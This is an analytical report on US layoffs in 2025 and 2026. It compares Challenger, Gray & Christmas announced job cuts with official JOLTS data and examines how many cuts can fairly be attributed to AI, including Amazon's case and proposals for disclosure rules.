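Payroll growth slowed because hiring was weak. Employers hired 63.0 million people in 2025, 1.5 million fewer than in 2024. Total separations also fell, by 251,000, to 62.8 million. Layoffs rose by 1.2 million, but quits fell by 1.3 million, to 38.0 million. Hiring may have fallen partly because employers had fewer resignations to replace. Layoffs made up 33.8 percent of separations, up from 31.7 percent in 2024.

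The unemployment rate moved much less than the payroll figures. It was 4.3 percent in August, 4.5 percent in November and 4.4 percent in December. But unemployed people were finding it harder to get hired. KPMG's chief economist, Diane Swonk, wrote that the median length of unemployment had reached its highest level since the US emerged from the pandemic. At the end of the year, unemployed people outnumbered job openings by almost a million, the widest gap since 2017 outside the pandemic, according to Indeed Hiring Lab.

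### Setting 1.17 million announced cuts beside the official total

Employers laid off or discharged about 19.5 million workers from January to November 2025, according to official monthly estimates. They announced 1,170,821 job cuts over the same period, equal to 6.0 percent of that number.

Many announced cuts never become layoffs, and employers never announce most layoffs. The two counts therefore overlap only partly, and the 6 percent figure is not the share of all layoffs that Challenger found.

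The overlap between announced job cuts and the layoffs in official statistics can be small. JOLTS recorded only about 100,000 federal layoffs and discharges in 2025, including routine ones, while Challenger counted 289,363 cuts to federal staff under "DOGE Actions".

The ratio also varies from year to year. The next table uses full-year figures. The 2008, 2009 and 2011 figures come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover* (2014) and the 2020 figure from its *Job Openings and Labor Turnover* (2021), so they don't include later revisions.

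| Year | Announced job cuts | Layoffs and discharges | Layoffs per announced cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 1,223,993 | 24,028,000 | 19.6 |
| 2009 | 1,288,030 | 26,444,000 | 20.5 |
| 2011 | 606,082 | 20,805,000 | 34.3 |
| 2020 | 2,304,755 | More than 41 million | About 18 |
| 2024 | 761,358 | 20,014,000 | 26.3 |
| 2025 | 1,206,374 | 21,239,000 | 17.6 |

The last column varies because announcements are not a steady sample of layoffs. Employers announced twice as many cuts in 2025 as in 2011, while official layoffs were only 2 percent higher. The Challenger count can therefore double with almost no change in how many people employers dismiss.

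### Did layoffs reach recession levels?

Official layoffs in 2025 were only 80 percent of their 2009 level and about half of their 2020 level. Announced job cuts were closer to their 2009 total, at 94 percent. In November 2025 The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that job cuts had reached "levels typically seen in recessions" and were on par with 2008 and 2009, which is true of announced cuts.

The gap between 2025 and 2008–2009 is wider after adjusting for the size of the workforce. Monthly layoffs and discharges averaged about 1.5 percent of employment in 2008 and about 1.7 percent in 2009, when the full-year total equaled 20.2 percent of average employment. In 2025 the monthly rate averaged 1.1 percent and never exceeded 1.2 percent.

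Workers were also more willing to quit than they are in a recession, when few leave a job because they doubt they can find another. In 2009 employers laid off 26.4 million people and only 21.0 million quit. In 2025 there were nearly 1.8 quits for every layoff, although quits had been falling as workers became more cautious.

### Warning sign or a few large employers?

Some economists took the announcements as a sign that a fragile labor market was getting worse. Bernstein described it as "low-hire, low-fire". Unemployment can stay low in such a market as long as layoffs do, but laid-off workers have few openings to turn to, so a fairly small increase in layoffs can do more harm than it would when companies are hiring freely. Bernstein thought the warning signs in November barely amounted to a yellow light, and expected unemployment to rise by a few tenths of a percentage point. Pavlina Tcherneva,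 an economist at Bard College, was more worried. She told Marketplace that the slowdown in hiring was turning into layoffs and that the labor market was moving toward "a vicious cycle".

Other economists thought a few famous companies were getting too much attention. In ABC News' *Should recent layoffs at major companies worry you?* (2025), Cory Stahle of Indeed said the layoffs involved tens of thousands of workers out of about 160 million. Ioana Marinescu, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania, said that hiring at other companies often offsets such losses but gets less coverage. Yardeni QuickTakes noted that October's jump did not show up in jobless claims, and attributed the cuts in warehousing and technology mainly to rising productivity. That explanation is doubtful for warehousing, given that UPS was reducing its business with Amazon.

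The official data support parts of both views. The benchmark revision later showed that the labor market was weaker than the data available in November had suggested, and low jobless claims were weak evidence that it was healthy. In July 2025, FXStreet's *Waiting for the other shoe to drop* (2025) had estimated that claims would need to reach 255,000 to 265,000 a week to stop payroll growth if hiring held steady. Claims were far below that level in late October, but payroll growth nearly stopped anyway because hiring slowed.

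But the sceptics were right about the Challenger count. Two companies probably accounted for about half of October's total, and layoffs in the official data fell in the next two months. The evidence of labour-market weakness in 2025 comes mostly from hiring, payrolls and the length of job searches, which a count of announced cuts does not measure.

### Whether Challenger counts predict layoffs

Announced cuts tend to rise when the labor market weakens. Moeller (2008), in *Challenger Layoffs Near Recent High*, compared the three-month average of announced cuts with the three-month change in payroll employment over the previous ten years. He found an inverse correlation of 76 percent, so payroll growth was usually slower when announcements were high. But a correlation over the same months does not show that announcements give advance warning.

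In November 2025, SoFi compared job-cut announcements with initial unemployment claims and found that the two usually moved together, especially during spikes. It therefore expected "a notable rise" in claims once the official releases resumed. Layoffs and discharges fell in November, so a lasting rise in claims is unlikely to have followed.

Statistical Ideas had reached a less favorable conclusion in 2014, based on comparing charts of the series rather than on statistical tests. It judged that initial claims showed where the labor market was heading better than Challenger's figures did, and just as promptly. It also found that the government's count of mass layoffs, which ended in 2013, had signaled downturns about a year before Challenger's figures.

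Econbrowser's *Layoff Announcements* (2026), a post on an economics blog, reports a test of whether announced cuts help predict layoffs. It uses quarterly data on seasonally adjusted announced cuts and JOLTS layoffs, which begin in December 2000, and excludes the pandemic. The test, known as a Granger causality test, found that past announcements improve a prediction of layoffs that already takes past layoffs into account. The result was significant at the 1 percent level, which means that a result this strong would be very unlikely if announcements contained no useful information about later layoffs.

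The finding is the best evidence that the Challenger count has some predictive value, but the post does not estimate how many layoffs follow a given number of announcements. Its seasonal adjustment also uses the whole series, including data that a forecaster at the time would not have had.

The quarterly figures for job cuts announced in 2025 exclude government cuts here because federal agencies relied so little on layoffs.

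| Quarter (2025) | Announced cuts outside government | Layoffs and discharges, all employers |
|---|---|---|
| First | 217,607 | 5,200,000 |
| Second | 238,073 | 5,332,000 |
| Third | 190,991 | 5,420,000 |
| Fourth | 251,536 | 5,217,000 |

In each quarter of the second half of the year, announced job cuts and official layoffs moved in opposite directions. They match better if layoffs are compared with the previous quarter's announcements. Announcements rose in the second quarter and layoffs rose in the third, then announcements fell in the third and layoffs fell in the fourth. But two matching changes are weak evidence, and the differences in layoffs are small for a survey this imprecise. Econbrowser expected layoffs to rise going into 2026, but the first official estimate for January, 1.6 million, showed no increase.

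Recessions are even harder to predict from announced job cuts. Econbrowser's *The Layoff Announcement-Labor Force Ratio and Recessions, 1989-2025* (2026) divides announced cuts by the size of the labor force. The ratio rose before or during the first quarter of each recession in the period, but it also jumped in 1998, 2011 and 2015, when no recession followed.

FXStreet found that WARN notices track payrolls more closely than Challenger's announcements do, and with a more consistent lead. In state data, Krolikowski and Lunsford found that every 1,000 additional workers under notice were followed by about 270 more initial unemployment claims the next month. Notices rose sharply in October 2008, two months before JOLTS layoffs did.

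The two economists also tested whether the notices improved forecasts, using only notices dated before each forecast. For 2008 to 2019, adding them improved predictions of the unemployment rate more than two months ahead, but the gains were modest and many were significant only at the 10 percent level. The notices also tracked layoffs at workplaces with at least 50 employees (a correlation of 0.81) much more closely than layoffs at smaller ones (0.38). Challenger's count probably also tracks layoffs at small workplaces less closely.

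## How many of the cuts were due to AI

Challenger listed 54,694 of the 1,170,821 job cuts announced from January to November 2025 under Artificial Intelligence. That is 4.7 percent of the total, or 6.2 percent if cuts listed under DOGE Actions are excluded. AI ranked sixth among the reasons, behind DOGE Actions, market and economic conditions, closings, restructuring and cost-cutting.

Almost all of these cuts came in the second half of the year. The table combines the firm's monthly reports with a figure for the first half from HR Dive, a trade publication for human resources managers.

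| Period (2025) | AI-attributed cuts | All announced cuts | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–June | 75 | 744,308 | 0.01% |
| July and August | 10,300 | 148,054 | 7.0% |
| September | 7,000 | 54,064 | 12.9% |
| October | 31,039 | 153,074 | 20.3% |
| November | 6,280 | 71,321 | 8.8% |
| December | 142 | 35,553 | 0.4% |
| Full year | 54,836 | 1,206,374 | 4.5% |

October accounted for 57 percent of the AI-attributed cuts through November, and July, September and October together accounted for about 88 percent. The total had already passed 10,000 by the end of July, according to CBS News' *AI is leading to thousands of job losses, report finds* (2025), so August added very little.

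Cuts attributed to AI reached 31,000 in October and had dropped by December. These swings reflect when a few large employers made announcements and how Challenger classified them, rather than changes in what AI could do. September's figure is exactly 7,000, which suggests one or two plans with round numbers.

The 2025 count is more than three times the 16,989 cuts that the firm attributed to AI in 2023 and 2024 combined. The count for the first eleven months of 2026 is even higher, at 142,393, according to *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site CFi.CN.

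### How a cut comes to be listed under AI

Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) points out that the AI count reflects the reasons employers give and does not independently measure what caused each cut. The monthly reports do not describe any check on whether an employer had a working AI system when it announced the cuts.

Challenger, Gray & Christmas makes stronger claims about AI than this method supports. In its November 2025 release, the firm first gives the number of cuts for which employers cited AI that month. It then calls AI "responsible for" the cuts attributed to it that year and says AI had "led to" 71,683 since 2023. CBS News likewise reported that generative AI adoption "accounted for" more than 10,000 cuts through July.

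Challenger assigns each cut a single reason, so the AI total is not a sum of AI's partial effects. Suppose a company announces 10,000 cuts and would have made 8,000 of them without AI. Challenger could count all 10,000 under AI or none, depending on which reason it picks. These errors can overstate or understate AI's effect, and they are unlikely to cancel out in a year when a few plans make up most of the AI category.

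The category also seems to include cuts made to pay for AI. In its report for April 2026, Challenger, Gray & Christmas noted that technology companies announcing layoffs often cited their AI spending. Andy Challenger added that, whether or not AI was replacing individual jobs, "the money for those roles" was going to AI. The category could therefore include both a company that lays off recruiters to buy computer chips and one that replaces call center workers with a chatbot.

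### The 20,219 cuts under Technological Update

Challenger also has a category called Technological Update, which covers automation and new systems and which it labels "possibly AI". With those cuts included, the AI total is 74,913, or 6.4 percent of all cuts announced through November.

In July 2025, Andy Challenger said companies were using the term "technological update" more often than they had over the past decade. He suspected some AI cuts were falling into that category, according to HR Dive.

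He may be right about the wording of announcements, but the 2025 numbers are poor evidence for it. All but 219 of the cuts appear to come from one plan to cut 20,000 jobs, probably the one UPS announced in April. UPS was shrinking mainly because it was losing Amazon's parcels, and a sorting machine can eliminate jobs without the generative AI that the public debate is about.

The 6.4 percent is therefore best read as the share of cuts that Challenger linked to any technology. If the 20,000 cuts do belong to UPS, AI's share is closer to 4.7 percent.

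### Four things an employer may mean by AI

An employer that names AI as the reason for a cut may be describing any of four situations:

- **AI already does the work.** A chatbot answers questions that the dismissed employees used to answer. The employer can name the system, the tasks and roughly when the change happened.
- **Managers expect AI to do the work.** The company eliminates the positions first and counts on productivity gains that have not yet arrived.
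- **Money moves from wages to AI.** Nobody has automated the jobs, but the company wants to spend more on data centers, chips or AI engineers and saves on staff to do it.
- **AI makes an ordinary cut look better.** Sales are weak or the company hired too many people, and it would have cut the same positions if AI did not exist.

AI has replaced a worker only in the first situation. But AI also causes cuts when managers act on expectations about it or need money for data centers, since they would otherwise have kept the positions. People who ask how many cuts were "due to AI" may want the number of workers AI replaced or the number of all cuts it caused, and the Challenger count gives neither. Much of the argument over the 54,694 figure comes from confusing these two numbers. For example, showing that a company had no working AI system proves that AI did not replace its staff, but not that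 AI played no part in the decision to cut them.

### What Amazon said about its cuts

Amazon is the most important test case because its October cuts probably make up a large part of the AI total. The table of reasons in the October report from Challenger, Gray & Christmas has few categories that could include them.

Challenger could not have put all of Amazon's cuts under restructuring, the category that best matches Amazon's own explanation, because it had only 7,588 cuts in October and Amazon confirmed 14,000. If Challenger counted 30,000, as the state figures suggest, only AI and cost-cutting were large enough to include them. UPS probably accounts for about 45,000 of the 50,437 cuts attributed to cost-cutting, so Amazon's would have to be under AI. If Challenger counted 14,000, they could also fit under market and economic conditions.

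With 30,000 cuts under AI, Amazon would make up 97 percent of October's AI total and 55 percent of the total through November.

Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had told employees in a June 2025 memo that the company would "need fewer people doing some of the jobs that are being done today". He expected efficiency gains from AI to reduce the corporate workforce within the next few years, according to CBS News' *Amazon CEO says AI agents will soon reduce company's corporate workforce*. Amazon then had more than 1,000 generative AI services and applications finished or in progress (Fortune, 2025), which Jassy called a small fraction of what the company would build.

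Amazon's memo announcing the cuts, published on 28 October, instead describes them as a continuation of work begun the year before to remove layers of management and reduce bureaucracy, and as a way of "shifting resources" to the company's "biggest bets" (Amazon, 2025). The memo brings up AI near the end, in response to employees who might ask why a company that is performing well needs to cut jobs. It calls AI the most transformative technology since the internet and argues that companies now have to move faster, with fewer layers. It does not name any task that AI had taken over.

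Two days later, Jassy said on an earnings call that the announcement was "not really financially driven" and "not even really AI-driven, not right now, at least", according to Axios' *Amazon CEO says layoffs aren't about AI* (2025). He blamed the company's culture.

Challenger published its October count on 6 November, a week after that call. The count is supposed to record the reasons employers give, so if Challenger listed Amazon's cuts under AI, it set aside Jassy's explanation. Challenger could defend that choice by citing the paragraph on AI in the memo or Jassy's forecast in June, but restructuring would have been the more natural label.

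Amazon's later statements are closer to Jassy's account. In its January 2026 memo announcing about 16,000 more cuts, Amazon (2026) again gave layers, ownership and bureaucracy as the reasons. It said the second round came because some teams had not finished reorganizing in October, and it did not mention AI as a reason. In December 2026 Amazon confirmed another round, affecting fewer than 1,000 people in units such as Kindle, books and human resources (Betz, 2026, *Amazon cuts white-collar jobs across Kindle, books and HR units*). The company again said that AI was not behind the cuts (Grace L., 2026, *Amazon Layoffs Hit Hundreds as Company Says AI Isn't to Blame*).

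*Amazon Layoffs*, an article in CRN, a magazine for technology resellers, contrasts the June forecast with the October and January cuts, and says Amazon's leaders did not discuss how AI affected their decisions about those cuts. That is true of the January memo but slightly too strong for the October one, in which Amazon gave AI as a reason for wanting to be leaner.

No public evidence supports the idea that AI was already doing the work of 14,000 people at Amazon. An expectation about what AI would do is a better explanation, since Jassy had stated one four months earlier. It is also plausible that Amazon cut jobs to shift money toward AI, since it was increasing its AI spending while cutting costs elsewhere. Jassy said the cuts were not financially driven, which counts against this, though he may have meant only that the company was not short of money.

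Amazon's chief executive publicly played down AI's role in the cuts, so the usual accusation that companies use AI as an excuse for layoffs does not fit Amazon. He had reason to play it down, since telling 14,000 people that software had made them redundant would also have alarmed the remaining employees. But the program to remove layers of management began before the cuts, and nothing in the public statements contradicts this. AI was probably one influence on the size and timing of the cuts, but nobody outside the company can say how large.

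### Klarna and Procter & Gamble

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, is a clearer example of an employer that used AI to do work its staff had done. In May 2025 it slowed its AI-driven job cuts after concluding that they had gone too far, according to a Bloomberg article cited by HR Dive. Klarna may not be in the Challenger count, because the count covers employers based in the United States.

In November 2026, the household-goods maker Procter & Gamble said it planned to reduce its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 percent by 2030, Challenger, Gray & Christmas reported. According to CFi.CN, the company plans to do this through automation. With a range and a deadline four years away, the plan is a forecast and cannot describe work that machines have already taken over. The company may end up cutting more or less.

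Andy Challenger described a wider pattern of this kind in commenting on the November 2026 figures. He said consumer goods makers and insurers were "tying AI and automation to long-term plans", according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026), a repost of an article from The Hill.

### The case that the count is too high

Critics call it "AI washing" when a company wrongly blames layoffs on AI. A company with falling sales has a motive to do this, because citing AI makes it look modern and efficient instead of weak.

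Investors sometimes reward companies for announcing a move into AI. Shares in the shoe company Allbirds rose about 600 percent after it announced a pivot to AI, according to CBS News' *AI emerges as a top cause of layoffs*. Because Allbirds was changing its business, the rise shows that investors were keen on AI companies in general, but not that they reward layoffs more when the employer blames AI.

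Research described by Tom's Hardware offers better evidence because it looked at what the companies had built. It found that companies announcing AI-related layoffs rarely had a mature AI system ready to fill the roles, and more often made the cuts for financial reasons. It did find that customer service staff, software developers and junior technical workers were under pressure from AI.

This is a serious objection to any claim that AI had replaced all the workers in the count, but a weaker one to the category itself. A company with no finished system may still be cutting jobs because it expects to have one or is spending the money on building one.

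Oxford Economics, a forecasting firm, also supported the charge of AI washing in a January 2026 report. According to Fortune (2026), the report cited Challenger's figure of about 55,000 cuts that employers attributed to AI. The figure shows that AI played a small part even by employers' own account. They attributed four and a half times as many cuts, 245,086, to market and economic conditions over the same eleven months. But a count of stated reasons cannot show whether those reasons are true, so it is not evidence that employers misdescribed the 55,000 cuts.

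Employers blamed AI for more than 54,000 cuts in 2025 and tariffs for fewer than 8,000. Economists quoted by The Guardian found this gap hard to believe, according to Human Resources Director's *US firms accused of ‘AI‑washing’ job cuts*. They thought tariffs, excess hiring during the pandemic and the pursuit of profit were more likely causes of many of the layoffs, and one called it "implausible" that such a new technology had already had so large an effect.

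The gap between the AI and tariff counts may be due more to undercounting of tariff-related cuts than to overcounting of AI-related ones. Companies had a political reason to avoid blaming tariffs, since the White House had publicly attacked Amazon over a "tariffs explainer", according to a headline carried by CBS News. Challenger also files some tariff-related cuts under market and economic conditions, so the tariff count could be low even if the AI count is accurate.

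The best evidence that the published figure is too high is the count's Amazon entry. Challenger probably attributed 30,000 Amazon cuts to AI, but Amazon confirmed 14,000 and denied that AI was behind them. Correcting the entry doesn't require guessing at employers' motives. Using the confirmed number would lower the AI total through November to 38,694, and accepting Jassy's denial and removing Amazon entirely would lower it to 24,694.

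### The case that the count is too low

Andy Challenger said some companies avoid tying layoffs to AI because they "don't want press on it", HR Dive reported. He was trying to explain why his firm had found only 75 cuts attributed to AI in the first half of 2025, even though technology companies were talking about AI constantly that year.

His view deserves some weight because he has spoken to many employers, but he was also explaining a surprisingly low number in his own data. The count of 75 cuts may have been close to the truth for those months. If employers were keeping silent about AI, the silence did not last, because they or the firm's researchers linked more than 48,000 cuts to AI between July and October.

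Some AI cuts could be counted under other reasons. Challenger listed 128,255 cuts under restructuring through November, about 80,400 under cost-cutting and 21,918 with no reason given. A company that cuts a layer of staff because AI has made its other employees faster can truthfully call that a restructuring. Even a modest amount of misclassification would change the AI count substantially. If one in ten of the restructuring and cost-cutting cuts were really due to AI, the AI total would rise by almost 21,000, though there is no evidence that the proportion is one in ten.

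Technology companies announced 153,536 cuts through November, nearly three times the number attributed to AI across all industries. Even if every AI-attributed cut had been in technology, 64 percent of the industry's cuts would have had some other stated reason. In the December report from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, Andy Challenger blamed the industry's cuts on both AI and "over-hiring over the last decade".

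The more important omission is jobs that disappear without an announcement. A company can shrink without laying anyone off or announcing anything, by not replacing people who leave or by hiring fewer graduates than the year before.

In late October 2025, Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell said that several large companies had cited AI as a reason for pausing hiring or for layoffs, according to Fortune's *CEO Andy Jassy says Amazon’s 14,000 layoffs weren’t about cutting costs* (2025). In the September report from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, Andy Challenger said that AI was making it difficult to find positions, "particularly for entry-level engineers".

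Challenger's hiring figures are consistent with this if Amazon's 250,000 seasonal jobs are excluded. Technology companies announced plans for 8,084 other hires through November 2025, 45 percent fewer than the 14,707 a year earlier.

But technology companies had other reasons to hire less, including having hired too many people in earlier years. Announced hiring plans also cover only a tiny part of actual hiring. The figures show that a count of job cuts could miss a large effect of AI, but they don't show that there was one.

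### What surveys and labor data add

Surveys can cover employers that don't announce their job cuts. In October 2025, Goldman Sachs asked its investment bankers about their corporate clients. According to Fortune, the bankers reported that 11 percent of the clients were laying people off because of AI, and about a third of those in technology, media and telecommunications.

The survey is limited as a measure of job cuts due to AI because the bankers were answering for other companies and the result counts companies, not jobs. A client that dismissed 20 people because of AI has the same weight as one that dismissed 2,000. The 11 percent therefore does not contradict the 4.7 percent, but it suggests that cuts linked to AI were spread over more employers than the few with large plans in the Challenger tables.

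Far more employers expect to cut jobs because of AI than are doing so. In a World Economic Forum survey published in January 2025, four in ten employers expected to reduce their workforce where AI could automate tasks, HR Dive reported. That is nearly four times the share in the Goldman Sachs survey, though the two surveys asked different questions of different groups of companies.

One possible reason for the gap is that many early projects failed. Office of Rep. Foushee (2025), a report by a member of the House of Representatives, cites an MIT study in which 95 percent of the business AI pilots examined never moved beyond testing. Companies had invested an estimated $30–40 billion in generative AI. If most pilots never went into regular use, AI can hardly have been doing the work of most of the people whose job cuts employers attributed to it.

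That inference has limits because employees often use general AI tools without any company pilot, and a team that works faster may need fewer people. The finding also covers only the tools and projects of 2025, so it can't be used to predict what later systems could replace.

Estimates of how many jobs AI could affect are much larger than any count of layoffs. Fortune cites a November 2025 MIT report that found existing AI systems could complete the tasks of nearly 12 percent of the workforce. Goldman Sachs predicted that AI could displace 6 to 7 percent of US workers if companies adopted it widely. Six percent of the labor force of about 171 million is more than 10 million people, nearly 190 times the number of AI-attributed cuts announced through November.

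Challenger counts announced job cuts attributed to AI, while the estimates measure how much work AI could do. An AI system may be able to complete a task long before a company buys it, reorganizes the work around it and decides that it needs fewer people. The gap between the figures is therefore not evidence that Challenger missed millions of cuts or that the estimates are wrong.

Researchers have mostly not found large effects of AI on employment. According to Fortune, the Yale Budget Lab, a policy research center, was among those that saw no major disruption in the data by early 2026. Elena Magrini, an economist at the labor data company Lightcast, said of the idea that AI was replacing workers en masse, "We are not seeing that in the labor data." She was speaking to Human Resources Director in October 2026. According to CFi.CN's summary of several studies, AI has not caused mass unemployment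 so far, but it has had larger effects on people early in their careers, and large companies that adopted it have had relatively high layoff rates.

These findings are good evidence against mass replacement. They don't show whether 54,694 is too high or too low, because a number that small would not show up in national data. If all 54,694 had been dismissals carried out from January through November, they would have made up 0.3 percent of layoffs and discharges in that period.

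Official figures by industry are not much better. They show that layoffs in the information industry rose by 52,000 in 2025, which is close to the number of cuts attributed to AI, but probably by coincidence. The industry includes film studios, publishers and telephone companies, while many of the cuts attributed to AI were probably at Amazon, most of whose business is classified elsewhere.

### How far the share could move

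The next table shows the AI share of announced cuts under different assumptions, as a percentage of the published total of 1,170,821.

| What counts as AI, January–November 2025 | Cuts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AI category without an Amazon entry of 30,000 | 24,694 | 2.1% |
| AI category with Amazon reduced to the confirmed 14,000 | 38,694 | 3.3% |
| AI category as published | 54,694 | 4.7% |
| AI and Technological Update | 74,913 | 6.4% |
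| The above plus all restructuring, cost-cutting and cuts with no stated reason | 305,503 | 26.1% |

The last row is an extreme case, not an estimate, because it includes the October cuts at UPS and many plans with no known link to AI. It shows that AI could not have caused most of the cuts announced in 2025 unless employers and Challenger also mislabeled many federal cuts, store closings, bankruptcies and cuts blamed on the economy.

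Employers' public statements are consistent with attributing between 2 and 6 percent of the cuts to AI. The share in which AI played some part may well be higher, because companies rarely explain a restructuring in detail. The share in which AI had already taken over the work was probably lower than 4.7 percent, given Amazon's explanations and the shortage of mature AI systems.

### Asking employers to report AI's role

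Politicians have used the Challenger figures partly because there is no official count of layoffs by cause. The office of Rep. Foushee, for instance, notes that AI was the second most cited reason for job cuts in October 2025. But that ranking depends on how Challenger counted Amazon's cuts. If it had included only the confirmed 14,000, the AI total would have been 15,039, and AI would have ranked fourth that month, behind cost-cutting, economic conditions and closings.

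States could collect better information through WARN notices, which employers already have to file. In March 2025, New York began asking on its form whether technological innovation or automation contributed to the layoffs. An answer on a state form is more useful than a remark on an earnings call because it refers to a particular site, date and number of workers. But the question covers only layoffs large enough to require a notice, and an employer that wants to avoid publicity can still say that it is restructuring.

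Connecticut has taken a different approach, with a law that would require employers to disclose AI's role in hiring and firing decisions. The law had not taken effect when Tech Jacks Solutions, a technology blog, discussed it after the April 2026 Challenger report. Including hiring matters because layoff notices don't cover applicants whom a company turned away.

In November 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, which would require large companies and federal agencies to report regularly to the Department of Labor on layoffs caused by AI. The bill as introduced also covered positions that employers decided not to fill because of AI, which neither WARN notices nor the Challenger report can capture.

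All of these rules depend on how they define AI's role. An employer asked only whether AI "contributed" could answer yes if it had a working system, hoped to have one, or needed money to buy one. To separate these cases, a rule could require employers to report which tasks the system performs, when it began performing them, and how many of the eliminated positions consisted mainly of those tasks. Magrini similarly advises companies to start with a defined problem and measure whether AI solves it better than the existing method. Human Resources Director adds that a plan that doesn't specify the work to be redesigned looks a lot like plain cost-cutting.

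## 2026: fewer announced cuts, more of them attributed to AI

Employers announced 692,510 job cuts from January to November 2026, 41 percent fewer than the 1,170,821 they announced in the same months of 2025. Cuts attributed to AI rose from 54,694 to 142,393. The overall total returned to near its level for the same months of 2023 (686,860) and 2024 (722,566).

Most of the figures in the next table come from Challenger, Gray & Christmas's monthly releases. September's total comes from *美国9月企业裁员人数创四年同期新低，但招聘意愿降至十五年同期低谷* (李, 2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. The AI figure for March comes from Trading Economics' *November US Job Cuts Remain Elevated* (2025), a page whose news feed also covers later months. The AI figures for October and November come from Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026). Those for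 February and September were calculated by subtracting the other months from the published totals.

| Month | All cuts, 2025 | All cuts, 2026 | AI-attributed, 2026 | AI share, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 49,795 | 108,435 | 7,624 | 7% |
| February | 172,017 | 48,307 | 4,680 | 10% |
| March | 275,240 | 60,620 | 15,341 | 25% |
| April | 105,441 | 83,387 | 21,490 | 26% |
| May | 93,816 | 97,006 | 38,579 | 40% |
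| June | 47,999 | 45,849 | 14,029 | 31% |
| July | 62,075 | 33,429 | 10,970 | 33% |
| August | 85,979 | 52,881 | 3,462 | 7% |
| September | 54,064 | 43,281 | 3,961 | 9% |
| October | 153,074 | 43,994 | 1,265 | 3% |
| November | 71,321 | 75,321 | 20,992 | 28% |
| Eleven months | 1,170,821 | 692,510 | 142,393 | 21% |

Employers announced 108,435 job cuts in January 2026, the highest January total since 2009. UPS announced 30,000 as it gave up more of its Amazon business, and Amazon announced 16,000. Together they made up 42 percent of the total. The other 62,435 cuts were still a quarter more than all employers had announced in January 2025. Hospitals and other health care companies announced 17,107, their most since April 2020, and Challenger, Gray & Christmas blamed high labor costs and lower payments from the public health insurance programs Medicaid and Medicare.

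Andy Challenger thought companies had decided on most of January's cuts at the end of 2025, and he took this as a sign that employers were "less-than-optimistic" about the year ahead. The count fell by more than half in February, then rose for three months. Technology companies drove that rise, announcing 33,361 cuts in April and 38,242 in May. Those two months accounted for about 40 percent of the cuts they announced through November.

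Employers announced 33,429 cuts in July, the lowest monthly total in two years. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *June 2026 Challenger Report* (2026) calls the first half's 443,604 cuts the second-highest total for the period since 2020, behind only 2025, but the first two quarters of 2023 add up to a higher total, 458,209, in the report's quarterly table.

August's increase came partly from consumer goods makers Procter & Gamble and Estée Lauder, and from meat producer Tyson, which was short of cattle. *U.S. Companies Announce Fewest October Job Cuts in Three Years* (Bramwell, 2026) reports the fewest October cuts since 2023. November's total then rose 71 percent to the highest for that month since 2022. Ohio, Missouri and Illinois had 33,312 of the November cuts, compared with 3,543 a year earlier, so a few large plans probably account for much of the increase.

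### Where the fall came from

Government cuts fell from 308,091 to 23,794, which accounts for 59 percent of the total decline. Cuts by all other employers fell 22 percent. The next table covers January to November of each year. Its 2025 retail figure is the sum of the monthly counts, and its 2025 warehousing figure is calculated from the 77 percent fall that Challenger published.

| Industry | 2025 | 2026 | Change | Percent |
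|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government | 308,091 | 23,794 | −284,297 | −92% |
| All other employers | 862,730 | 668,716 | −194,014 | −22% |
| Warehousing | About 93,000 | 21,355 | About −72,000 | −77% |
| Retail | 91,954 | 20,932 | −71,022 | −77% |
| Media | 17,163 | 6,305 | −10,858 | −63% |
| Non-profits | 28,696 | 22,487 | −6,209 | −22% |
| Health care | 48,557 | 45,082 | −3,475 | −7% |
| Food | 34,165 | 41,912 | +7,747 | +23% |
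| Consumer products | 43,337 | 51,131 | +7,794 | +18% |
| Insurance | 5,973 | 13,921 | +7,948 | +133% |
| Technology | 153,536 | 178,450 | +24,914 | +16% |
| Transportation | 16,777 | 45,685 | +28,908 | +172% |

In the first half of 2026, the fall in announced cuts was almost entirely federal, with government accounting for 90 percent of it. Employers outside government announced only 7 percent fewer cuts than in the first half of 2025. From July to November, they announced 40 percent fewer than a year earlier.

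Outside government, October 2025 accounts for slightly more than half of the eleven-month decline, and cuts in the other ten months fell by only about 13 percent. The October 2025 total probably includes about 45,000 repeated or unconfirmed cuts at UPS and Amazon. Without them, the decline outside government would be about 18 percent instead of 22 percent.

Announced retail cuts fell in 2026 because nothing happened on the scale of February 2025, when several chains were closing and retailers announced 38,956 cuts. Retailers announced 20,932 cuts through November 2026, fewer than the 28,440 they announced in the first nine months of 2024.

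The figures for warehousing and transportation are misleading when read separately, because Challenger appears to have moved UPS from one industry to the other. It evidently counted the company's 2025 cuts under warehousing but the 30,000 announced in January 2026 under transportation. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *August 2026 Challenger Report* (2026) attributes the rise in transportation to "elevated costs and shifting trade conditions", but without those 30,000 cuts, transportation would have had about 15,700, slightly fewer than in 2025. Together, the two industries announced about 39 percent fewer cuts than in 2025.

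The increase in technology job cuts shrank during 2026. The sector's year-to-date total was 83 percent above 2025's at the end of June, 52 percent above at the end of August and 16 percent above at the end of November. The gap narrowed after August because technology companies announced about 5,600 cuts in October 2026, compared with 33,281 in October 2025.

The number of cuts announced in 2026 looks ordinary compared with 2024. Employers outside government had announced 684,405 cuts by the end of November 2024, 2 percent more than over the same period of 2026. If December 2026 matches December 2025, the full-year total will be about 728,000, between the totals for 2023 and 2024.

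### The rise in AI-attributed cuts

AI was the most common reason for job cuts in every month from March to July. Employers attributed 38,579 cuts to AI in May, the most since Challenger, Gray & Christmas began tracking the category in 2023, according to the firm's *May 2026 Challenger Report* (2026). By the end of that month, AI-attributed cuts in 2026 had passed the 54,836 for all of 2025.

Restructuring replaced AI as the leading reason for cuts in August, and market and economic conditions led from September to November. Employers cited AI for only 8,688 cuts from August to October, less than a quarter of May's figure. The AI count had largely followed cuts at technology companies, which fell from nearly 36,000 a month in April and May to about 7,500 a month in those three months.

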